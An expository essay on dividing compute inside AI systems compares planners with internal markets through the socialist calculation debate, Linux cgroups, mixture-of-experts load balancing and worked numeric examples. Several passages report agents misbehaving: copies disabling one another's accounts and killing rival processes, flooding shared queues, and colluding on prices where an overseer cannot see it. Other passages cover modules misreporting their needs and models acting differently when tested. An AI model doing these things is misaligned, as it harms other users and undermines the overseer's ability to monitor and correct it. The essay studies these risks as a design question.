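# Markets versus central planning for allocating compute inside an AI system

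## Dividing compute among the parts of an AI system

A large AI system consists of many parts that share the same hardware. Some are ordinary programs, some are sub-networks inside a neural network, and some are agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. The compute they use consists of processor time, memory and, for agents, calls to a language model, which cost money for every token (a fragment of text, often a short word). Compute is finite, and the parts cannot use the same hour of processor time. Every such system therefore has some way of dividing compute, even if nobody planned it and the rule is just first come, first served.

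The two broad options are to have a central component set each part's share of compute, or to give the parts budgets to pay for what they use. Economists argued over much the same choice for national economies in the socialist calculation debate, which began in the 1920s. In an AI system, the choice affects how much useful work the hardware does. It also affects safety, because whatever divides the compute has power over every part, and a part that can skew the division in its own favour has some power over the whole system.

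### Where compute runs short

Operating systems have faced this problem longest. Linux lets an administrator put programs into groups and divide a machine among the groups. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* describes several rules for this. A limit caps what one group may use, a protection shields some amount from the demands of other groups, and an allocation reserves an amount for one group alone. Linux usually divides processor time by weight. Each group has a weight from 1 to 10,000, and its share is that weight divided by the total weight of all active groups, so when a group falls idle, its share passes to the rest.

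Mixture-of-experts models divide compute more finely, within a single neural network. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called "experts". For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) notes that routers without a balancing mechanism tend to send most tokens to a handful of experts, which can badly hurt both quality and efficiency. The chips that hold an expert also have memory for only so many tokens at once, so some designs cap the number each expert can take. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines this cap as the number of tokens in a batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety margin. With eight tokens, four experts and no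 margin, each expert takes at most two tokens.

DeepSeek's models balance the load on their experts with a correction that works much like a price. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the rule as p ← p + ε(L − A), where A is the number of tokens an expert has just received, L is its target, ε is a step size, and p is a bonus that the router adds to the expert's score. When an expert is overloaded (A above L), its bonus shrinks, and the router sends some tokens elsewhere at the next step. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls a related term a "price", which rises when an expert gets too much work. The experts have no budgets and pay nothing, so a price can be useful even in a system that isn't a market.

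Teams of language-model agents are the newest case. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. One lead agent was responsible for dividing the work among 999 helpers, and the agents claimed tasks and logged results in a shared database. When the researchers ran whole teams on one shared machine, it ran out of memory, disk or processor time at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs of that size had to stop or start again. In the large run, each agent had its own small virtual machine. This removed the bottleneck by using more computing resources, and the team still produced about two billion tokens of model output.

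Without an allocation scheme, agents can use up a shared resource just by requesting it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000.

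### Modules, planners and internal markets

A *module* is a part of an AI system that uses compute and whose output other parts depend on. It can be a program, an expert sub-network or an agent. The *planner* is the central component that sets every module's share of compute. In language-model systems, engineers often call it the orchestrator. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a single controller as the dominant design, and *MarketBench* (2026) says commercial coding agents rely on one too.

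In an *internal market*, modules use budgets to buy compute or the right to act. Gemp and colleagues built one in which each agent buys the current state of a task at auction, works on it, and sells the result to the next agent. The agents' bids determine the sequence of steps, so nobody plans it in advance.

The *overseer* is the people, or the trusted system acting for them, who must be able to understand, correct and stop the whole system. The Fermat run shows why the overseer should not be confused with the planner. The planner in that run was the lead agent, which ran on the same model as the helpers, so any fault in that model was also a fault in the planner. The overseer was the researchers and two pieces of software: a classifier that checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor that reviewed the team's actions offline.

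Real systems mix markets and central planning. A market still needs someone to issue the budgets and run the auctions, and a planner may compute prices internally, as the mixture-of-experts router in effect does. It is therefore useful to know who decides how much compute each module gets, and whether a module gives anything up when it takes more.

### When a module has an objective of its own

If every module served only the whole system, dividing compute would be little more than a calculation. It becomes harder when a module has an objective of its own, meaning that its behaviour tends to raise some quantity other than the value of the whole system's work. Even a very simple program, with nothing resembling a desire, can have an objective in this sense.

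The simplest way for a module to get such an objective is for someone to put it in the module's instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to move one piece of server software to a new programming language, but gave each copy a different language and did not tell any of them about the other copies. The copies took each other for saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes in a loop. The models were identical within each trial, so the conflict came from the instructions. But with Mythos 5, one of the newer models in the study, 98% of the trials ended in a truce.

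An agent's objective can also come from training. Gemp and colleagues left the language models that do the work unchanged and trained only a small network that sets each agent's bids. In their first-price auctions, that network learned to raise the agent's own profit.

Selection can favour habits that earn wealth even if no one wrote or trained them into the agents. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for control of the next step, and value flows backward along successful sequences of actions. Agents gain wealth when their actions open the way to productive next steps and lose it when they lead into dead ends. If poor agents drop out, the survivors will be those whose habits earn wealth. Selection will also favour any habit that earns wealth without helping the task.

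Many modules have no objective in this sense. A single training process shapes all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model and their router, and no expert has a separate score to maximize. Overload among experts is therefore an efficiency problem rather than a result of competing objectives.

### Three tests for a scheme

The first test of an allocation scheme is how much value the system gets from a fixed compute budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that a multi-agent system should have to beat the best single agent on the same budget, counting communication. A message of m tokens uses about 2m tokens of that budget, because one agent writes it and another reads it. Many teams look worse by this standard than their raw scores suggest. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single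 agent on equivalent tasks. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a coding benchmark, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings.

It is hard to hold the compute budget fixed when comparing designs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents, requesting the same number of thinking tokens for each. In one set of results, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent led 55% to 51% at 1,000 tokens, while the chain led 46% to 33% at 100 tokens. At that smallest budget, the chain also wrote nearly four times as many visible words as the single agent, so part of its lead probably came from compute that the budget did not count.

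Deciding how to divide compute also uses compute. In *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a planner split a fixed sum of money among the phases of an agent pipeline, such as planning, writing code and revising it. At the tighter budget, working out the split cost an additional amount equal to about a third of the budget.

The second test is *ease of oversight*, which is whether the overseer can tell which module got what and why, and can change the division or halt everything. Linux makes halting easy. An administrator can write "1" to a control file to kill every program in a group and in all the groups beneath it, even programs that are copying themselves at the time. Knowing why a module got its share is usually harder, especially when the reason lies in the learned weights of a bidder or a router.

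The remaining test is *resistance to subversion from within*, meaning how hard it is for a module to gain compute or influence that serves its own objective against that of the whole. Even a simple module can do this. The Linux scheduler tracks whether each task has had more or less than its fair share of processor time. A task that had run up a debt by exceeding its share could once have cleared it by sleeping briefly. The Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler* describes how this is prevented. A sleeping task stays on the queue, and its debt fades only gradually. Control groups block the more direct method of raising one's own share. Someone given control of a group can subdivide its share at will, but has no access to the files that set the share.

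There may be no scheme that does well on all three criteria. An equal split is easy to understand, and modules can't manipulate it through their reports because it ignores them. How much value it loses depends on the task. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that it lost 5 to 6 points on coding problems, where most of the budget belonged in the revision phase, but had no measurable loss on a question-answering pipeline whose phases mattered about equally.

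A market can also fail less visibly, because agents can collude even when every price is public. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game, where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings board to match one another's prices exactly. An overseer reading that board would have seen every price but no sign of an agreement, because the agents were no longer exchanging messages.

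### A running example

To illustrate these tensions with numbers, suppose three modules share 100 processor-hours. Module i produces value aᵢ ln(xᵢ) from xᵢ hours, where a is 50 for the first module, 30 for the second and 20 for the third. The logarithm makes each additional hour worth less than the one before, which is a reasonable first guess for most work. The task is to divide the hours so that the total value is as large as possible.

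The best split is 50, 30 and 20 hours. A little more time for module i adds value at a rate of aᵢ/xᵢ per hour, the slope of its value curve. If this rate were higher for one module than for another, moving some time to the module with the higher rate would raise the total value, so the rate must be the same for all three at the best split. The hours must therefore be in the ratio 50 to 30 to 20, and these numbers add up to 100.

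| Module | a | Best split (hours) | Value of one more hour | Equal split (hours) | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 33.3 | 0.6 |

The common figure of 1.0 is the *shadow price* of compute: the extra value the whole system would get from one more hour. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's planner searches for this number, but its value curves level off, so a phase can end up with no money. With logarithmic value curves, every module gets some time because the first small amount is worth so much. Linux weights of 50, 30 and 20 would produce the best split without a search. If module 3 fell idle, the same weights would give the other two 62.5 and 37.5 hours, again the best split.

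The equal split produces 6.9 fewer units of value than the best split, and would need about 107 hours to match what the best split produces in 100. This loss is modest, given that anyone can check the equal-split rule and no module can influence it.

The planner needs the three values of a to find the best split, and often only the modules have them. Suppose the planner requests these values, and module 3 reports 50 instead of 20. The planner then allocates 38.5, 23.1 and 38.5 hours. Module 3 gains 13.1 units of value, the other two lose a total of 21.0, and the system ends up 7.9 units below its best. The planner would have done better by splitting the hours equally without requesting any values.

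## The socialist calculation debate and what carries over to software

The planner in the running example went wrong because it relied on what a module reported about itself. Economists have argued about this and related problems since 1920, in a debate over whether a socialist state could run an economy without a market in machines, land and raw materials. Some of their arguments depend on facts about people that don't hold for modules.

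### Mises and the missing prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owned every factory could not tell a good use of resources from a wasteful one. He allowed that people would still trade consumer goods, and that the authorities would learn something about what people wanted if, say, five cigarettes came to exchange for one cigar. But machines and ore would never change hands, so they would have no prices. A new railway, for example, would make transport cheaper, but building it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Without a common unit, nobody could add up these costs and compare them with the savings.

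Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the unit. Mises answered with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to produce. The second takes nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. They are equal when counted in labour, but the first uses twice as much of the scarce material. It is easy to make the same mistake with compute. Two modules may each use ten processor-hours while one occupies four times as much memory. A count of processor-hours leaves out this difference, which matters if memory is scarce.

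Two of Mises's qualifications matter for software. He accepted that an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation, because it could repeat a pattern that already worked. Similarly, a system with a fixed workload can run on compute shares that an engineer tuned once. He also accepted that the departments of a large firm can keep separate accounts and see which are doing well, because they use prices from markets outside the firm. An AI system is in a similar position because its operator pays a market price for processor time and tokens. Mises's original argument therefore does not show that a planner inside such a system must fail.

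Mises granted that a central authority might value a resource by working out what would be lost without it, but he objected that the answer would not be in a uniform unit like money. An AI system with a numerical score has such a unit, so an engineer can estimate a module's value by switching it off, rerunning the task and reading the change in the score. The problem returns when the system has no good score, as when it has to write a persuasive report.

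In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, with managers who tell employees what to do, if markets allocate resources so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market. Engineers can measure both sides of that comparison for compute, since auctions and planning both use processor time or tokens. The better choice may well differ between a scheduler that divides milliseconds and a team of agents that divides a day's work.

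### Lange's board and Hayek's reply

Mises's essay reached English readers in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection edited by the economist Friedrich Hayek. By then the argument had moved on to mathematics. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a system of simultaneous equations could describe an efficient socialist economy, and that solving it would give a price for every good. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

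In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a central board could set prices by trial and error. The board would announce prices, and the managers of state firms would have to choose the cheapest combination of inputs and produce until making one more unit cost as much as its price. The board would then raise the price of anything in short supply, lower the price of anything in surplus, and repeat. The correction that balances load across the experts in DeepSeek's models works in nearly the same way.

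Mises had considered a similar scheme in 1920 and rejected it. He wrote that if a state coal syndicate sells to a state iron syndicate, no real price can form unless each owns the means of production it uses. By this standard, any internal market in software is an imitation, because a designer issues the budgets and can take them back. Prices in an imitation market can still reflect a shortage of memory as well as those in a real one, but they may work less well if they are also supposed to reflect somebody's own judgement about an uncertain future, backed by something they stand to lose.

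Hayek (1945) gave the best-known reply to Lange's side of the debate in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that if one mind had all the relevant facts, the remaining problem would be one of logic, and the solution would make a little more of each resource equally valuable in all its uses. This condition gave 50, 30 and 20 hours in the running example. But the facts never exist in one place. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central board because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what should be done.

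Prices carry enough of the information people need. When a tin mine closes, or when someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tens of thousands of users then economise on tin, though hardly any of them know which of the two things happened. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers that worked like prices, because otherwise it would have to solve the whole problem again after every small change. So Lange and Hayek both thought an efficient economy needed something like prices, but they disagreed about who could find them.

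The debate now included four separate claims against planning: that the planner cannot compute the answer, cannot gather the data, cannot get honest data, and cannot discover what nobody yet knows. People often conflate these claims, but some hold up much better than others when the economy consists of software.

### Computing the answer

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange declared the first claim obsolete. He now answered Hayek and Robbins with "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old and slow computing device whose prices overshoot and may never settle, with each adjustment making some people richer and others poorer. He admitted that in 1936 he had simply assumed prices would settle under his own procedure. He still left a role for markets where a problem was too large for any computer.

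National economies were that large. In a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev recalled the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's quip that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out a fully checked plan for the following year. The calculation is usually much easier inside an AI system. The running example takes one line of arithmetic, and a thousand modules with similar value curves would be only slightly harder.

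Allocation gets harder when modules make all-or-nothing requests, such as for a particular chip, tool and data set at the same time. Choosing the best combination of such requests is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even so, Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, noted that software could already find the best allocation of up to hundreds of items, and a nearly optimal one for thousands. They thought communication was a bigger constraint than computation in practice.

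### Gathering the data

A planner can examine modules more closely than any planning board could examine people. It may be able to read a module's weights, inspect its memory, and rerun a copy of it on the same input. Hayek's objection to planning from statistics is much weaker here, because the planner can look at a module's exact state instead of a summary.

Hayek thought that practically every individual has some advantage over all others because he has unique information. This premise is also weaker for a team of agents that run on the same language model. The agents share everything the model learned in training and differ only in what each has read and done since it started. Most of that can be recorded in a log.

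Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make a similar argument about human firms. They expect AI to turn local know-how into databases and model weights that a head office can copy at almost no cost, and to increase the amount of information that a head office can process. One of their cases is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used an early version of such a system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

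Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each decide how much effort to put into, say, a café. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so the parties bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if bargaining fails, so she bargains from a stronger position and has more reason to invest effort. If her knowledge of the neighbourhood can't be transferred, the total value is higher when she owns the café. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both cafés and coordinate them.

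Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α be the fraction of her return in partnership with headquarters that she could achieve alone. The bargaining rule gives the partnership a weight of 1/6 and the manager's fallback a weight of 1/2. Central ownership therefore motivates more effort if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, a coordination gain of more than 60% is enough, though a smaller gain can be too.

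The second part of the model limits headquarters to processing K of N cafés. For managers in equal positions, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can process five cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can process all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that better AI will favour the centre, but they also describe forces that favour decentralisation. Signals take time to travel, so a controller on the spot can sometimes react sooner, and nobody can list every contingency in advance, even for machines.

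The model's case for local ownership mostly disappears when the managers are modules. A café manager invests effort because she'll keep part of the gain, whereas a developer can train a module without promising it anything. Without the fallback term, the condition becomes λ > N/K, which depends on how many modules the planner can follow. If it can follow 100 out of 1,000, the formula guarantees that central planning does better only if coordination multiplies returns more than tenfold.

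Monitoring a module also uses compute, and even with full access the planner may not be able to tell what the module will achieve. A language model's weights don't contain a list of the problems it can solve, so the surest way to find out whether an agent can fix a particular bug is often to let it try. In the running example, trying each of the three modules for 50 hours would take 150 hours, and the budget is only 100. A full-length trial also does the work itself, so the planner would learn what the work was worth only after using the compute it was trying to allocate.

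Short trials take less time, but the planner needs some knowledge of how early progress relates to later progress. If it knew that all three value curves were logarithmic, it could find all three values of a by running a two-hour trial of each module, for six hours in total. Without any knowledge of the curves, it might learn very little from two hours of work about the next forty-eight.

#### How much the modules have to communicate

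Suppose the planner leaves the modules where they are and asks them questions. Nisan and Segal worked out how much communication this takes. In their model, each agent alone knows its value for every possible allocation, all agents follow the procedure honestly, and the aim is to maximise the sum of the values. They proved that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal *supporting prices*, at which each agent would choose exactly what the allocation gives it. Since the model assumes honesty, prices have a use that has nothing to do with incentives.

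In the running example, the planner could announce the split of 50, 30 and 20 hours together with a price of 1.0 per hour. When module 1 has x hours, its marginal value is 50/x per hour, so at that price it would buy 50 hours. The other two can check their shares in the same way. If all three shares pass, the split is the best one, and no module has had to describe its value curve. A single price is enough here because the hours are interchangeable and each is worth less to a module than the one before.

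The economist Leonid Hurwicz had started this line of work decades earlier. He treated an economic system as a way of exchanging messages and asked how large the messages must be. As Nisan and Segal recount, Hurwicz, and later Mount and Reiter, proved a version of Hayek's intuition. In an economy without increasing returns or indivisible goods, no mechanism can confirm that an allocation is efficient with fewer numbers than market prices do. The proof excludes mechanisms that pack many numbers into one, where a tiny error in the message would completely change its meaning.

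The result is much less favorable to markets when the items are different and indivisible. An agent may then value a combination at more than the sum of its parts, and in general every combination needs its own price. With L items there are 2^L − 1 combinations, more than a billion for 30 items. Accepting a less than optimal allocation barely reduces the communication needed. With two agents, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half of the possible value. To guarantee any more than half with 40 items, the agents must send about 138 billion bits (16 gigabytes) in the worst case, which Nisan and Segal point out would take 164 years to type.

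A data centre can move 16 gigabytes in seconds, but each extra item nearly doubles the amount of data. For 60 items, the same formula gives about 15 million gigabytes. This bound applies to any procedure that gathers the information by exchanging messages, so it applies to both planners and markets.

The theorem's assumptions suggest two ways around it. A designer can make the compute as interchangeable as possible. If the units are identical, the agents can get within any chosen percentage of the best total with communication that grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. If the items are different but can substitute for one another, one price per item is enough. The planner could also work out a module's values from its code, so they are no longer private and the theorem doesn't apply. The planner gains much less if it has to treat the module as a black box and learn its values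 from test runs. Nisan and Segal note that the minimum number of questions is then the number of bits the theorem requires divided by the number of bits in each answer. If each test run returned 64 bits, the case with 40 items would take more than two billion runs.

### Getting honest data

All of this assumed honest agents. In 1940 Hayek had doubted that Lange could assume his managers would be honest. As Jacek Kochanowicz summarises the objection in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the board would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations, and would have to work out what each factory could have produced by other methods. It was also unclear what would stop a manager from cheating.

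Hurwicz also formalized this worry, calling a rule *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. In 1972 he showed that in a small exchange economy where people can refuse to trade, no incentive-compatible rule always leads to an efficient outcome. The result applies to markets as well as planners. A large buyer can understate its demand to bring the price down, just as module 3 exaggerated its needs in order to get a larger share.

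The planner of an AI system has remedies that Lange's board did not. It can copy module 3, run the copy for two hours and compare the result with the module's report. Its designers can also change the module's objective to reward it for the value of the whole system's work. A board could tie managers' bonuses to the success of the national economy, but each manager would affect the economy so little that the bonus would hardly change their behavior. In software, the reward can be as large as the designers like because it is only a number used in training. But if the reward is a budget that buys compute, a larger reward leaves less compute for other uses.

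These remedies have limits. A language model that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Rewriting a module's objective works only as well as the training that instils it, and is hardest when the operator rents the module from another company and can't see or change its weights. Such a module is much more like one of Lange's managers than a program the planner can inspect and change.

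### Discovering what nobody yet knows

The fourth claim holds even if every module is honest and transparent. The Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner reads Mises's original argument as treating the market as an entrepreneurial process, in which people find opportunities that nobody had noticed. He thinks the debate led the Austrians to state this view explicitly. Huerta de Soto's *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* goes further and argues that without ownership and enterprise, the information a planner would need to gather never comes into existence. Peter Boettke and co-authors give the same reply to people who expect AI to make planning work. They argue that more computation does not replace competitive discovery, because a computer can only process knowledge that someone has already produced.

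Lange saw part of this problem and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought markets were bad at long-term investment because present prices reflect present conditions. For example, the television industry created the demand for television sets, so earlier prices could not have reflected it. His remedy was to choose a goal for the economy and compute the future shadow prices that followed from it. But that calculation requires a list of the production methods that will be available, which the Austrians argued nobody has.

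In an AI system, the missing knowledge might be which strategy will complete a proof or which of two program designs will run faster. The planner can start several copies of an agent from the same point, give each a different strategy, and move compute to whichever does best. A country can't rerun a year of its economy with one thing changed, so software can make discoveries through planned experiments much more easily, and it doesn't need rival owners to do so.

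A planner choosing experiments will tend to give compute to the ones it estimates to be most valuable. In an internal market, a module with savings can spend them on an approach the planner would have rejected, and lose them if it is wrong. A planner can partly imitate this by reserving some compute for trials picked at random. In the running example, reserving 10 of the 100 hours would give up 10.5 units of value, so the trials would have to produce at least that much, though a useful discovery could keep adding value in later rounds.

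How much a market adds also depends on how different the modules are. Human entrepreneurs disagree because they have different experiences and knowledge. A thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same guesses and miss the same opportunities, even if each copy has its own budget. A market that includes several different models, or agents with long and separate histories, has a better chance of funding an idea that a single planner would miss.

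## How a central planner allocates compute

A central planner repeatedly estimates what each module could achieve with different amounts of compute, allocates compute to get the highest estimated total value, and revises its estimates after observing the results. Choosing the allocation is a standard constrained optimization problem. Its solution includes a shadow price for compute, which is the value that one more unit would add, even if nobody buys or sells anything.

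### The shadow price

In the running example, the planner chooses the hours x₁, x₂ and x₃ to maximise

50 ln(x₁) + 30 ln(x₂) + 20 ln(x₃), subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 100.

The usual method replaces the limit with a charge of λ for every hour used. The planner then maximises

50 ln(x₁) + 30 ln(x₂) + 20 ln(x₃) − λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 100).

λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. At the maximum, a tiny change in any module's hours makes no difference to this expression, so aᵢ/xᵢ = λ, or xᵢ = aᵢ/λ. The three shares add up to 100/λ, which must equal 100, so λ is 1 and the best split is 50, 30 and 20 hours.

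The multiplier is the shadow price. If the planner divided H hours in the best way, another hour would add 100/H units of value, which is 1 when H is 100. Ten extra hours would add 9.5 units and lower the shadow price to 0.91. An operator who can rent processor time should therefore rent more whenever an hour costs less than the shadow price. If the modules had more compute than they could use, the shadow price would be zero. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) makes the same point about whole economies, where all the shadow prices are exactly zero once production can satisfy every want.

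Each scarce resource has its own multiplier, which solves the problem Mises raised about counting only labour. Suppose module 3 uses four gigabytes of memory while it runs and the others use one gigabyte each. The usual split would need 160 gigabyte-hours, but only 130 are available. The best split now gives modules 1, 2 and 3 56.25, 33.75 and 10 hours respectively, with shadow prices of 0.52 per processor-hour and 0.37 per gigabyte-hour. At those prices, the resources used in an hour of module 3 are worth 2.0, and those used in an hour of either other module are worth 0.89.

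Nobody owns anything in these calculations. The economist George Feiwel (1978) explains this with a distinction Lange had relied on. In the ordinary sense, a price is the rate at which people exchange two goods in a market. In a wider sense, it is "the terms on which alternatives are offered". Allocating resources well requires prices only in the wider sense. A planner can calculate these if it knows its own preferences and what each module can produce.

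### Finding the price by trial and error

A planner that doesn't know the value curves can find the price by Lange's method. It announces a price, and each module requests hours until another hour would be worth less than that price. The planner adds up the requests, changes the price by 0.01 for every hour of excess demand, and repeats. If it starts at a price of 2, the modules request 50 of the 100 hours, so excess demand is −50 and the price falls by 0.5.

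| Price | Module 1 requests | Module 2 requests | Module 3 requests | Total | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | −50.0 |
| 1.50 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 1.17 | 42.9 | 25.7 | 17.1 | 85.7 | −14.3 |
| 1.02 | 48.8 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The next price rounds to 1.00. The planner can run all these rounds before it allocates any hours, and each round requires only one number from each module. The modules have no budgets and pay nothing, so a module with its own objective loses nothing by requesting too much. The method therefore depends on honest requests.

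The method works this quickly because 0.01 happens to be a very good step size for this problem. With a step of 0.001, the price takes 46 rounds instead of three to reach 1.02. With a step of 0.03, the price goes from 2 to 0.5, then 3.5, 1.36 and 0.57, and never settles. Lange compared the procedure to a servomechanism, a machine that uses feedback to correct its own errors, and such machines can also overshoot.

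Lange's board uses only the latest price and the latest requests. A procedure proposed by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud also uses earlier replies. *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, by Albert and Hahnel, describes how the centre announces prices and each producer replies with its best plan at those prices. The centre assumes that each producer could carry out any plan it has submitted, or any mixture of those plans. It then finds the best overall plan on that assumption and derives new prices from it. Each round takes more work than in Lange's scheme, but the planner gradually builds a model of every module. If it already knew that the value curves were logarithmic, one round would be enough, because a module that requests 25 hours at a price of 2 must have *a* = 50.

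### Load balancing inside a neural network

Mixture-of-experts models use a similar procedure during training. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version that DeepSeek uses. The router adds a bonus, called a bias, to each expert's score. The bias starts at zero. After each batch of training text, it falls by 0.001 if the expert was overloaded and rises by 0.001 if it was underloaded. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, not how much weight their outputs get.

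*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* shows why this amounts to planning with prices. The router has to assign tokens to experts so as to maximise the total score, while giving each token K experts and each expert L tokens. Each expert's load limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the expert's price, and the bias is that multiplier with a minus sign. The router subtracts the price from each expert's score, sends each token to the K experts with the highest adjusted scores, and then updates the prices. Optimisation researchers call this a *primal-dual* method because it alternates between improving the assignment and improving the prices. Solving the whole problem for every batch would slow training too much, so DeepSeek's rule takes one step per batch.

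In an example with four tokens and two experts, A and B, each token needs one expert and each expert should take two tokens. The tokens' scores favour A over B by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, so without prices A gets three tokens. If A's price is between 0.1 and 0.3 higher than B's, the third token moves to B, which balances the load with the smallest loss in total score. With DeepSeek's step size, the prices take about 50 batches to move far enough apart. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that for any best balanced assignment, there is a set of prices at which every token's assigned experts are also its highest-scoring ones after the prices are subtracted.

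The rule worked well in the original tests. Wang, Gao and colleagues compared it with the older method, an *auxiliary loss*, which adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective and so interferes with learning the task. In a model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 72% above its fair share with the auxiliary loss, but only 4% above it with the bias rule. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was also slightly lower with the bias rule, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. As in Lange's method, the step size mattered. A step of 0.0001 balanced the load slowly, and a step of 0.01 made the biases fluctuate late in training.

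The proofs that DeepSeek's rule balances load assume conditions that its training does not meet. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* proves that with E experts and fixed scores, every load eventually comes within E − 1 tokens of the target and stays there. In the paper's experiments, which had 64 experts and a target of 24,576 tokens each, that would be an error of less than 0.3%. But the proof requires a step so small that no two tokens ever make the same move at once. With 262,144 tokens in a batch, the step could be no larger than about 0.000004, and DeepSeek's is 250 times that. Scores also change during training. The paper analyzes that case separately, but its bound is for steps that shrink over time, whereas DeepSeek's rule always moves a bias by the same amount.

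The bias rule may not be enough by itself either. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek got better models by combining it with a weak auxiliary loss. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar combination, in which a slight penalty prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence of text. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns each token to experts according to the token's identity, without using prices.

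A price can also track the wrong resource. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes balance between experts from balance between devices. If several experts share a chip, it may not matter that one is busier than another, as long as the chips have similar total loads. *RankCast* (2026), a system for running finished models, therefore puts a price on hardware units instead of experts. It raises the price of units that have been overloaded every eight passes through the model.

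Balancing the load well can still make a model worse at some tasks, because equal loads are only a rough stand-in for the value of the whole system's work. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained a finished model further on computer code. Methods that used biases, which act as prices, balanced the load much better than an auxiliary loss did, but the models forgot more of what they had learned before. In one setting, perplexity on the older text (lower is better) was 6.28 with biases and 6.07 with the auxiliary loss. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that balancing pushed tokens about code onto experts that had specialised in other subjects.

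### Gradients as prices

Prices also closely resemble gradients, which neural networks use to learn. A gradient measures how much a small change in one of the network's intermediate quantities would change its final score. *Backpropagation*, the standard training method, calculates gradients by working backwards from that score. *price recursion is the rational theory of reward* lists John Wentworth among several people who have noticed similarities between markets and learning algorithms. Wentworth argues that a competitive supply chain calculates the same numbers as backpropagation.

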